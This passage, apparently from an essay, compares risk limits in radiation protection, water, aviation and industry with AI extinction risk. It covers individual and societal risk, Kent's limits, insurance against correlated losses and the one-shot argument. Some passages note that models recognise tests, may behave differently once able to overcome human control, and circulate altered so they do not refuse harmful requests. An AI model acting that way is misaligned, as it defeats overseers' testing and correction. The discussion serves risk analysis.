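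A person may be exposed to radiation from several sources at once, so the ICRP asks for an assessment of each source and of the total dose from all of them. Regulators can then give each site only part of the 1 millisievert limit. An operator can't treat its neighbours' emissions as part of the background. If it could, each new plant could add its own millisievert, and the limit would not cap a person's total dose.

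AI regulators could copy part of this by fixing the baseline at a date, for instance by comparing new models with what people could do before ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues did something close to this by giving the control group only ordinary internet resources. Such a control group is becoming harder to find, because search engines now answer many questions with a language model. Even with a fixed baseline, AI risks could not be added together as millisieverts can. One model might help an attacker design a pathogen and another might help produce it, and each might be of little use without the other.

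## Risk to one exposed person and risk to everyone at once

Regulators can add up millisieverts because one person receives them. Anyone setting a limit in the three sectors must first decide who is exposed, by what route and for how long.

### Who is exposed

The airline passenger is the easiest case because the airline has the passenger's name on a list and the exposure lasts only as long as the flight.

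Near a nuclear site, exposure depends on how people live. Someone who eats a lot of shellfish caught near the outflow pipe may receive several times the dose of a neighbour who eats no seafood. The ICRP therefore asks operators to calculate the dose to a "representative person", whose dose is typical of the more highly exposed people in the population. If the calculation produces a range of doses, the ICRP advises choosing this person so that no more than about 5% of the population would receive a higher dose.

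WHO's standard consumer is a 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day. When a chemical is especially dangerous to babies, WHO can instead use a 5-kilogram infant who drinks three-quarters of a litre a day. The infant drinks four and a half times as much water per kilogram of body weight, so the choice of consumer can change the limit by the same factor.

Once regulators have defined the exposed person, they can set a limit for each individual and check that it is met. A nuclear worker wears a badge that measures radiation dose, and the employer can move the worker to other duties if the dose gets too high. A water company that finds bacteria in a main can tell the households it supplies to boil their water. Compensation also becomes possible. Under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty, an airline is liable for up to a little over $200,000 for a passenger's death in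 an accident even if it was not at fault. British nuclear workers who develop cancer can apply to an industry scheme that uses their dose records to estimate the probability that radiation was the cause, and makes partial payments if that probability is at least 20%. People can also avoid some of these risks. A nervous traveller can take the train, and a household that distrusts the tap can buy bottled water, although moving away from a nuclear plant is expensive.

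The passenger is a real person, but radiation protection's representative person is usually hypothetical, and so is the 60-kilogram adult used for drinking water. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also calculates the risk to a "hypothetical person" when it advises on new housing near a chemical plant, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If drinking water causes one extra cancer among 100,000 people, doctors cannot tell which patient's cancer it caused. But these sectors have defined a route and an amount of exposure, so real people can compare their own exposure with those. For example, someone who drinks four litres of water a day can work out that their risk is about twice the calculated one.

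Some AI harms fit this pattern. Researchers can record how many minutes a day each person spends with a chatbot, and a bank can list the customers whose loan applications a model rejected. Even a cyberattack that killed tens of people would probably hit a group that somebody could describe in advance, such as patients who depend on ventilators at home. But if an engineered pathogen killed millions, or a loss of control ended in extinction, everyone alive would be exposed, and nobody could avoid the risk by declining to use the product. A limit for each person would still be possible, but it would leave out the most important fact about the risk, which is how many people could die at once.

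### The same individual risk with very different outcomes

HSE treats a one in a million annual risk of death as the boundary of "broadly acceptable" risk for any individual, whether a worker or a member of the public. It describes this as extremely small compared with the background risk of dying, which it puts at about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime. It would normally tolerate a risk of up to one in 10,000 a year for members of the public.

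Suppose that AI carries an extinction risk of one in a million a year. Each person's risk of dying from it is then also one in a million, so it meets HSE's stricter criterion. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8.2 billion × 0.000001 = 8,200 a year

and the chance of losing everyone at some point in a century is about one in 10,000.

A hazard that strikes people independently, as lightning does, could have the same individual risk as a one-in-a-million annual risk of human extinction. It would kill about 8,200 people every year, and in 19 years out of 20 the toll would be between about 8,000 and 8,400. The extinction risk would almost certainly kill nobody this year or next, but it could kill all 8.2 billion people at once. A disaster that killed 8.2 million people once every thousand years would have the same individual risk. A limit on individual risk treats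 all three alike, because individual risk doesn't depend on whether the deaths happen together.

Most people would want their children, or at least somebody, to outlive them, so they have a reason to prefer the lightning-like hazard, which leaves nearly everyone alive to look after the injured and bring up the orphans. The rare person who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer one of these hazards to another.

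HSE acknowledges that its individual criterion is incomplete, since an activity may expose each person to a low average risk and still be unacceptable because of the total risk across the population. It gives a railway disaster as an example of an event that can provoke this judgement. The problem is even more obvious for human extinction. At HSE's upper limit for the public, one in 10,000 a year, an extinction risk would mean 820,000 expected deaths a year and a 1% chance of extinction per century.

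### A limit for 50 deaths

Societal risk is a better measure for events that kill many people at once. Analysts usually plot it as an FN-curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents. On average, a fire that kills five people happens once in 1,000 years, a gas leak that kills 60 once in 10,000 years, and a larger leak that kills 300 once in 100,000 years. To find the frequency of accidents with at least 50 deaths, the analyst adds the frequencies of the two leaks and gets 0.00011 a year, or about once in 9,000 years. Repeating this for every minimum number of deaths produces a curve that steps down as the minimum rises.

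HSE considers a risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year, so the hypothetical plant would meet this limit. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where refineries and chemical stores stood close to houses. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as a standard for other major industrial sites.

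This criterion is a single point on a graph. To extend it to larger accidents, one has to decide how quickly the tolerated frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so the limit is 0.01 expected deaths a year for every size of accident. If a is 2, it must be 100 times as rare, which builds in an extra aversion to large disasters.

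| Deaths in one event, at least | Limit per year if a = 1 | Limit per year if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | about 10⁻¹² (1 in 820 billion) | about 10⁻²⁰ (1 in 130 billion billion) |

Even the looser version allows one in 100 million a year, Russell's figure for extinction, only for events that kill about a million people.

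HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so neither figure in the bottom row can be taken as HSE's view of AI. The human population is 164 million times larger than the group of 50 for which HSE set the limit, so setting a to 2 instead of 1 makes the result 164 million times stricter. The Canvey decision does not settle which value is right. No accident there could have killed more people than lived within reach of it, so ministers never had to consider how much worse it would be to lose a country, let alone everyone.

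Governments disagree on how likely an accident that kills many people can acceptably be. Dutch policy on hazardous installations lowers the acceptable frequency with the square of the number of deaths, with a guideline of one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in 10 million for 100 or more. For 50 deaths, the guideline is one in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than HSE's figure, although HSE also requires operators to reduce risk below its limit wherever reasonably practicable.

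A limit also has to specify what it applies to. HSE's limit covers a "single major industrial activity", such as all of one company's chemical plants on a site. If ten AI developers each received their own allowance of 10⁻¹², the world would face ten times that risk. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when they divided their total among a hundred failure conditions, but they at least had an estimate of how many conditions there were.

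HSE has used societal risk cautiously. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing operators to reduce risks that are a concern on societal grounds alone. *Societal Risk*, an HSE briefing for a group of outside specialists, sets out technical issues to resolve before regulators can give societal risk explicit weight in decisions about major hazards. If the method is hard to apply to a chemical works with a known number of neighbours, it can't give a precise answer for AI. It does show that a tolerable probability of killing one person is far too high for an event that kills everyone.

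### Compton's three in a million

Before AI, the clearest discussion of how small an extinction risk should be came from physics. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge theoretical physicist Adrian Kent complained that scientists had seldom asked the question. His first example was the atomic bomb.

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, later described the decision to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. By her account, Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

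Kent could not find a calculation behind this number. The Los Alamos report on the subject gave strong physical arguments that the reaction would not spread, but no basis for deriving a probability. In 2000 Kent consulted Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". As far as Kent knew, Compton never publicly corrected the interview, so Kent inferred that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk.

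Compton's limit has become a standard of comparison for AI. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* compares it with a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, and its writer used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The writer points out that 5% is about four orders of magnitude higher than Compton's limit, and roughly estimates that managers at a well-run American refinery routinely accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance a year of one death from a single source.

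The gap is enormous, but Compton's limit is a weak standard. It comes from one interview, given more than a decade after the event, and he was judging a weapon that he hoped would defeat Nazi Germany. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war was causing. By the essay's own account, its AI figure also covers a whole field rather than one project or one year. Compton's number is useful mainly because it shows how much risk one serious person would accept in an emergency, and the AI estimates are much higher.

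### The collider that could "safely" kill 120 people

In 1999 some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, about to start at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might destroy the Earth. They feared its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn every nucleus it touched into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups also looked for reassurance that depended less on theory.

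They reasoned that similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays hit the Moon, and each other, at very high energies, so if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone and stars should be exploding more often than astronomers observe. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to get upper bounds between about one in 10,000 and one in 5 billion, depending on their assumptions, and later tightened these bounds tenfold.

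A risk of one in 50 million sounds negligible. Kent noted that it is about the same as an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But he multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

The least reassuring of Busza's revised bounds, one in 100,000, implied 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought the government would never have allowed the collider to run if it had been certain to kill 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak.

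The one-in-50-million figure was an upper bound on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, and the true risk may have been zero. Kent argued only that scientists who call a bound reassuring enough on its own should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is exactly as high as the bound.

Both groups had described their results much more reassuringly. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade adds up to 1 over 50 million decades, so it was consistent with the collider destroying the Earth within that time. Busza and colleagues described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such phrases and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. According to Kent, the US government had by then authorised the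 collider, partly based on the original report, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

In a note added in 2015, Kent found another weakness in the Moon argument. Busza's bounds corresponded to one expected strangelet disaster on the Moon over its whole history. By the formula for clean records, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. Requiring the usual 95% confidence would make each bound about three times weaker.

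### From a waste dump to one in a million billion

Kent criticised other people's limits and derived his own from British radiation policy. The National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government, had published rules for underground disposal of solid radioactive waste. The risk of serious harm had to stay below one in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. Rare natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries had a separate limit of one in a million a year.

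These limits applied to the "critical group", the forerunner of the ICRP's representative person. It consisted of the people most at risk because of where or how they lived, and usually numbered between a few and a few hundred. Kent read the policy as saying that a chance greater than one in a million a year of killing about five people was unacceptable. He then asked what probability of killing everybody would mean the same number of expected deaths:

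10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

That is one in a million billion. Kent considered it the highest figure that could be consistent with the waste policy, and thought the right figure should be well below it, because people are usually more averse to one enormous loss than to many small losses with the same total.

Kent's derivation has a gap where it moves from individual risk to societal risk. The Board limited the risk to each member of the critical group, and the limit was the same whether the group had five members or 300. The rule did not give a number of deaths, so Kent had to supply one. With 300 instead of five, the answer would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 60 times looser.

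Still, the result is stricter than the 10⁻¹² that comes from extending HSE's criterion in proportion to deaths, because the two calculations start from different limits. HSE's limit for a large chemical site allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents of a given size, while Kent's reading of the waste rules allows 0.000005, about 2,000 times fewer. People tolerate more danger from an existing refinery than from a proposed waste dump. A more powerful AI system might seem closer to the proposed dump, since nobody has to shut anything down if developers don't build it.

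### Is it right to count expected deaths?

Alvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent's defence of the multiplication assumes that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one, and that a gamble is at least as bad as getting its average result for certain. If both assumptions are correct, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

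Kent presents aversion to risk as a basic principle of risk analysis, but it can conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose someone must choose between killing one of two people, named in advance, and tossing a separate coin for each to decide whether that person dies. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Many people would prefer the coin tosses, because it seems unfair to put all the risk on one person. But the tosses carry a one-in-four chance that both people die, so anyone who prefers them accepts a chance of a larger disaster for the sake of fairness. By this standard of fairness, an extinction risk has something in its favour, because everyone shares it equally.

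This weakens the argument for limits far below 10⁻¹⁵, which depend on a special aversion to large losses. It does much less to justify accepting the 120 expected deaths. Accepting them would mean believing that killing everybody is substantially *less* bad, per person, than killing one, which few people do.

Kent's limit also ignores benefits, which is a more serious problem. Kent accepts that 10⁻¹⁵ may be too strict once benefits are counted, because the collider might contribute to a discovery that saves lives. With today's population, an extinction risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year means one expected death every 120,000 years. If only present lives mattered, a medical AI that saved one person a year would easily be worth a slightly higher risk than that, but Kent's limit would forbid it.

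The same arithmetic gives much less support to accepting risks as large as some AI researchers estimate. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the minimum Hubinger gave, amounts to 820 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even an AI that prevented every death from now on would take about 14 years to offset that expected loss. No developer promises anything like that, and an AI that was only very useful would take far longer. The benefits of AI are therefore a good reason to reject 10⁻¹⁵ as a universal limit, but they don't come close to justifying a 10% risk unless someone expects AI to be almost unimaginably good for people now alive.

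Future people change the calculation in the other direction. Kent supposes, as a crude illustration, that about 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a century:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

If all the people who could live in the future are counted, extinction is 10 million times worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, and Kent's limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. A risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is trivial when only people alive today are counted, then means an expected loss of 100 lives a year. Kent finds some support for counting future people in the waste rules, which require that they be protected at least as well as people alive now. But protecting future people from leaking waste assumes that they will exist. Whether preventing them from existing harms anyone is a separate question, which Kent admits raises difficulties.

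Kent suggested asking whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so people who answer "yes" give great weight to the future. People who answer "no" can ignore the 10⁻²² figure. Kent did not know which answer most people would give, and the answer alone changes his limit by a factor of 10 million.

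Some of the people involved in the collider decision proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid impact. Kent put that natural risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He objected to the test because nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that far more die naturally. Russell used asteroids in much the same way for AI.

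Others told him that strict limits would halt science. He replied that Brookhaven could probably have lowered its bounds a great deal with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. That option is less promising for AI, because superintelligent systems have no natural record comparable to the Moon's.

### Why insurers dislike losses that arrive together

Insurers have a practical reason to distinguish separate losses from simultaneous ones. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 a year, with a standard deviation of about 10. With $140 million available to pay them, it would run short less than once in a thousand years.

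Now suppose that all the firms use the same AI model, and that any failure hits every one of them. Each customer's risk is the same as before, and the average cost is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year 10,000 claims totaling $10 billion bankrupt the insurer.

Even a slight tendency for claims to coincide causes trouble. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' claims (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the variance of the number of claims is

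np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of firms and p the chance that each one makes a claim. With 10,000 firms, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 claims to 100. Signing up more customers is the usual remedy for an insurer with unpredictable claims, but here it hardly helps, because the new customers share the weakness of the old ones.

Insurers cover some disasters that hit many people together, such as hurricanes. They can do this because a storm in Florida does not cause an earthquake in Japan, so reinsurers, which insure the insurers, can spread the losses across the world. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and could spread faster than a traditional catastrophe, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that Bolivar covered in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk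 from AI model failures*.

Insurers were already acting on this concern in 2025. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told regulators in Illinois that such claims would probably become more common. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* linked the requests to worries about "systemic, correlated losses" and to recent lawsuits. For several specialised kinds of liability cover, WR Berkley introduced what National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* called the first "absolute" AI exclusion.

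*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurers' organisation the Geneva Association, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The report nevertheless expected insurers to keep their limits low, partly because losses could be large and insurers can't easily check how well customers manage their AI. Demand was stronger among firms that had already suffered serious AI failures, which suggests the riskiest customers would be the keenest to buy.

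By 2026 the gap between available cover and potential liabilities was most visible at the AI developers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story, reported that Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, said of cover on that scale that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap, but even $10 billion is 200 times Munich Re's $50 million. The broker Marsh, which buys insurance for companies, objected to the exclusions, saying they would increase disputes.

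Later that year, Swiss Re noted that three providers controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024 (reported by cash.ch, *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*). One failure could therefore produce simultaneous claims from otherwise unconnected customers. In November, the broker Aon warned of systemic losses from failures at major technology providers (reported by Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

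Buying AI systems from several providers may protect a company less than it expects, according to research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen summarised in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). The company avoids depending on a single provider, but systems from different providers may share training data, design or ways of making decisions, so they can make the same mistake without any common supplier or outage. Such failures might become visible only as a pattern of complaints and lawsuits at separate firms. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in their independently written programs, but here it extends across whole industries.

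The Zurich researchers cited the worldwide computer outage of 2024 as an example of shared dependence. A faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. AI was not directly involved, but airlines and hospitals that had never dealt with one another had to cancel flights and appointments on the same morning.

This evidence concerns financial losses, mostly from lawsuits and interrupted business, and an insurer may refuse cover simply because it cannot work out a price. The exclusions therefore show that professionals who handle ordinary AI accidents distinguish sharply between separate and simultaneous ones, but not that an AI catastrophe with millions of deaths is likely. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen made the same distinction in a study described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He judged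 that insurers could cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but would find it much harder to cover failures that hit many organisations at once, or extreme events with little historical data.

When private insurers can't bear a loss, governments sometimes take it on, as in the public schemes for terrorism and natural disasters that the Zurich report mentioned. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended that Congress prepare federal support for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the American law that governs compensation for nuclear accidents. A government can cover such losses because it can tax people the disaster did not reach and borrow against their future income. That could work for a blackout that killed tens of people, and might work, with great difficulty, for a pandemic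 that killed millions. It would not work for extinction, because there would be no taxpayers or survivors left.

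## What changes when there is no second attempt

All three sectors rely on correcting their rules after harm occurs. Airliners have rounded windows because two Comets broke up, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes. People who fear extinction from AI object that nobody can correct a risk limit this way if the accident that exposes the error kills everyone.

### The one-shot argument

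The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning events that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. People usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this trial and error is unworkable for existential risks because no one would be left to learn from the error. Societies would have to foresee such a danger and pay to prevent it before it had ever happened.

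In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can study and correct an AI system as long as it is too weak to overpower them, but that their safety methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. By then, the developers will have been able to test those methods only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach once it has left. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. NASA could check the units on its next probe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody would survive a failed first superintelligence to build a second.

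Space probes also offer some evidence against pessimism. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering platform. Nobody had used this method before, and engineers couldn't rehearse it in full on Earth, but it worked the first time. However, NASA understood the physics of rockets and cables very well, and no adversary was trying to make the landing fail.

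The main disagreement is over how much developers can learn before the first attempt that could be fatal. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, agreed that developers have to succeed on that attempt, but not that they can learn little from earlier experiments and failures. If failures in weaker systems are informative, regulators can use precursors such as the Hugging Face attack to correct a risk limit several times before a fatal attempt becomes possible. If a system behaves differently once it is strong enough to overcome human control, those corrections may address the wrong behaviour. Models that recognise tests give some reason to worry about this, but nobody has shown how large the difference in behaviour would be.

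### Irreversibility, size and lack of repetition

The one-shot argument depends on irreversibility, which people often confuse with size and lack of repetition. Every death is irreversible, including the 241 on board Air India flight 171, but the airline industry can investigate the crash and change future aircraft. COVID killed about 20 million people, by Russell's figure, and health ministries can still apply its lessons.

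Lack of repetition also means there is no record to count. *We're all going to die?*, a 2026 essay on AI and international relations, classes existential threats as uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody has cases from which to construct a probability distribution. Extinction has no past cases, but severe reactor accidents had almost none when Farmer proposed his limits in 1967. An unprecedented event is one-shot only if it also rules out a second attempt, and reactor accidents did not, because regulators could revise the limits as accidents happened.

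Some small events are hard to reverse too. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download a copy and the developer can't recall it. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that a Hugging Face search turns up 15,000 models that users have altered so they shouldn't refuse any harmful request. Regulators took every 737 MAX out of service within days of the second crash, but they can't withdraw every copy of a published model.

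After a permanent loss of control over AI, people might survive and understand exactly what went wrong, but be unable to do anything about it. So a limit can be corrected only if somebody can find the cause of a failure and still has the power to act on it.

| Event | Can anyone investigate it? | Can anyone correct the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | Yes | Yes, by grounding or modifying the fleet |
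| Harm from a published model | Yes | Only in later models |
| Permanent loss of control | Perhaps | No |
| Human extinction | No | No |

### Many exposures, one failure

The term "one-shot" suggests that humanity would take the risk only once. Suppose instead that every release of a new frontier model carries the same small probability p of extinction, independently of the others. The chance of surviving n releases is

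(1 − p)ⁿ

Humanity cannot recover from extinction, so it has to survive every release. If each release independently has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 50 releases is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of extinction. After 500 releases the chance of extinction is 39%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this kind of failure "ruin", after the gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing. Their reasoning applies beyond genetically modified crops. If taking a tiny risk of ruin once is reasonable, taking it again is just as reasonable, and someone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. They add that surviving so far is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would call Russian roulette safe because the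 gun didn't fire last time. By the rule for clean records, 49 releases without extinction would still be consistent with a 6% risk at the fiftieth.

Ruin becomes certain only if the risk per release doesn't shrink fast enough. If that risk started at 0.1% and halved with each release, the total risk could never exceed 0.2%, however many releases followed. If it doubled each time, the chance of extinction within ten releases would be about 72%. AI developers are improving safeguards, which lowers the risk, and increasing capabilities, which raises it. A developer who wants to keep releasing models therefore has to show that the risk per release is falling, not just that each release is acceptable by itself.

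In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) criticises the related error of focusing on cumulative risk, rather than the risk in a single period, when calculating the value of reducing extinction risk. In the example of 50 releases, making one release perfectly safe would reduce the total chance of extinction only from 4.9% to 4.8%. A large reduction requires a safety measure that works at nearly every release. A precaution that covers one release is therefore less valuable than the cumulative figure suggests, which is a reason to prefer a permanent limit to a one-time pause.

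Taleb and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the possibility of ruin. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any probability of infinite harm above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk.

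If ruin counts as an infinite harm, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is as bad as one of 10⁻³. Even Taleb and colleagues don't believe this, since they call a rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "not quite worrisome". Refusing to build AI would also carry an infinite expected harm if AI had some chance of helping to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Taleb and colleagues would probably reply that a new technology meant to remove one danger tends to create others, so it is wiser to stop the activity that causes the danger. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of ruin.

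Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes a similar complaint about the AI debate. Once people count extinction as a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable, even though we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity.

The dispute over genetically modified crops shows how much depends on first deciding whether ruin is possible. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on the crops because altered genes could spread through ecosystems and the food supply worldwide. They did not apply the same principle to small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents stay local. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe to eat. Taleb and colleagues could fairly answer that a few decades are too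 short to exclude a small chance of ruin. But people could say the same about almost any technology that spreads widely, so they need an independent reason to think that a particular technology could ruin everyone. They disagree about whether there is such a reason for AI.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a developer does produce a careful analysis showing that the risk of extinction is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of catastrophe only if the analysis is sound. The full probability is

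P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed.

Say there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer refined the analysis until it gave one in a trillion, the total would barely change. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both unknown probabilities in their illustration, which raises the stated risk a thousandfold.

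One in 1,000 is an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of the medical literature, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate leaves out papers that are wrong but never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic.

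Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. The Mars orbiter's mismatched units were a calculation error. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a theory error, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, involved a model error. Physicists at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

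Homeland Security News Wire recommends that AI researchers follow the example of the wartime physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because they investigated an alarming possibility until the evidence could support a decision. This is good advice, and the physicists were right about the atmosphere. But the same scientific community later underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test, despite high stakes and a well-developed theory. They could correct their model of lithium afterwards, but no one would have survived to correct an equally bad error about the atmosphere. AI researchers don't have a comparable theory for calculating what a more capable model will do.

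The formula makes Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year hard to meet. Suppose a developer's safety argument puts the risk exactly at the limit but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000 a year. The total risk is then about one in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the limit. Adding detail to the argument could not fix this, because nearly all of the total comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

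Adding independent arguments could bring the risk from mistakes within Russell's limit. If two independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. With three, the chance would be one in a million, and the contribution from mistakes would fall to one in a billion a year, well below that limit. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider for using this structure. It argued that any black holes the machine made would evaporate, and that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature. It added that even neutral, stable black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

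A developer might likewise argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that it wouldn't use the ability, and that containment would stop it if it tried. These arguments are not independent if they all rely on the model behaving in tests as it will in use.

When a stated risk is close to zero, a mistake is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because nearly every other possible value is higher. For moderate probabilities, a mistake could just as easily have made it too high, so Ord and colleagues' reasoning is no reason to raise Hubinger's 10%. They also consider that their own paper might be wrong. Suppose their reasoning would raise a stated risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take reports at face value, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

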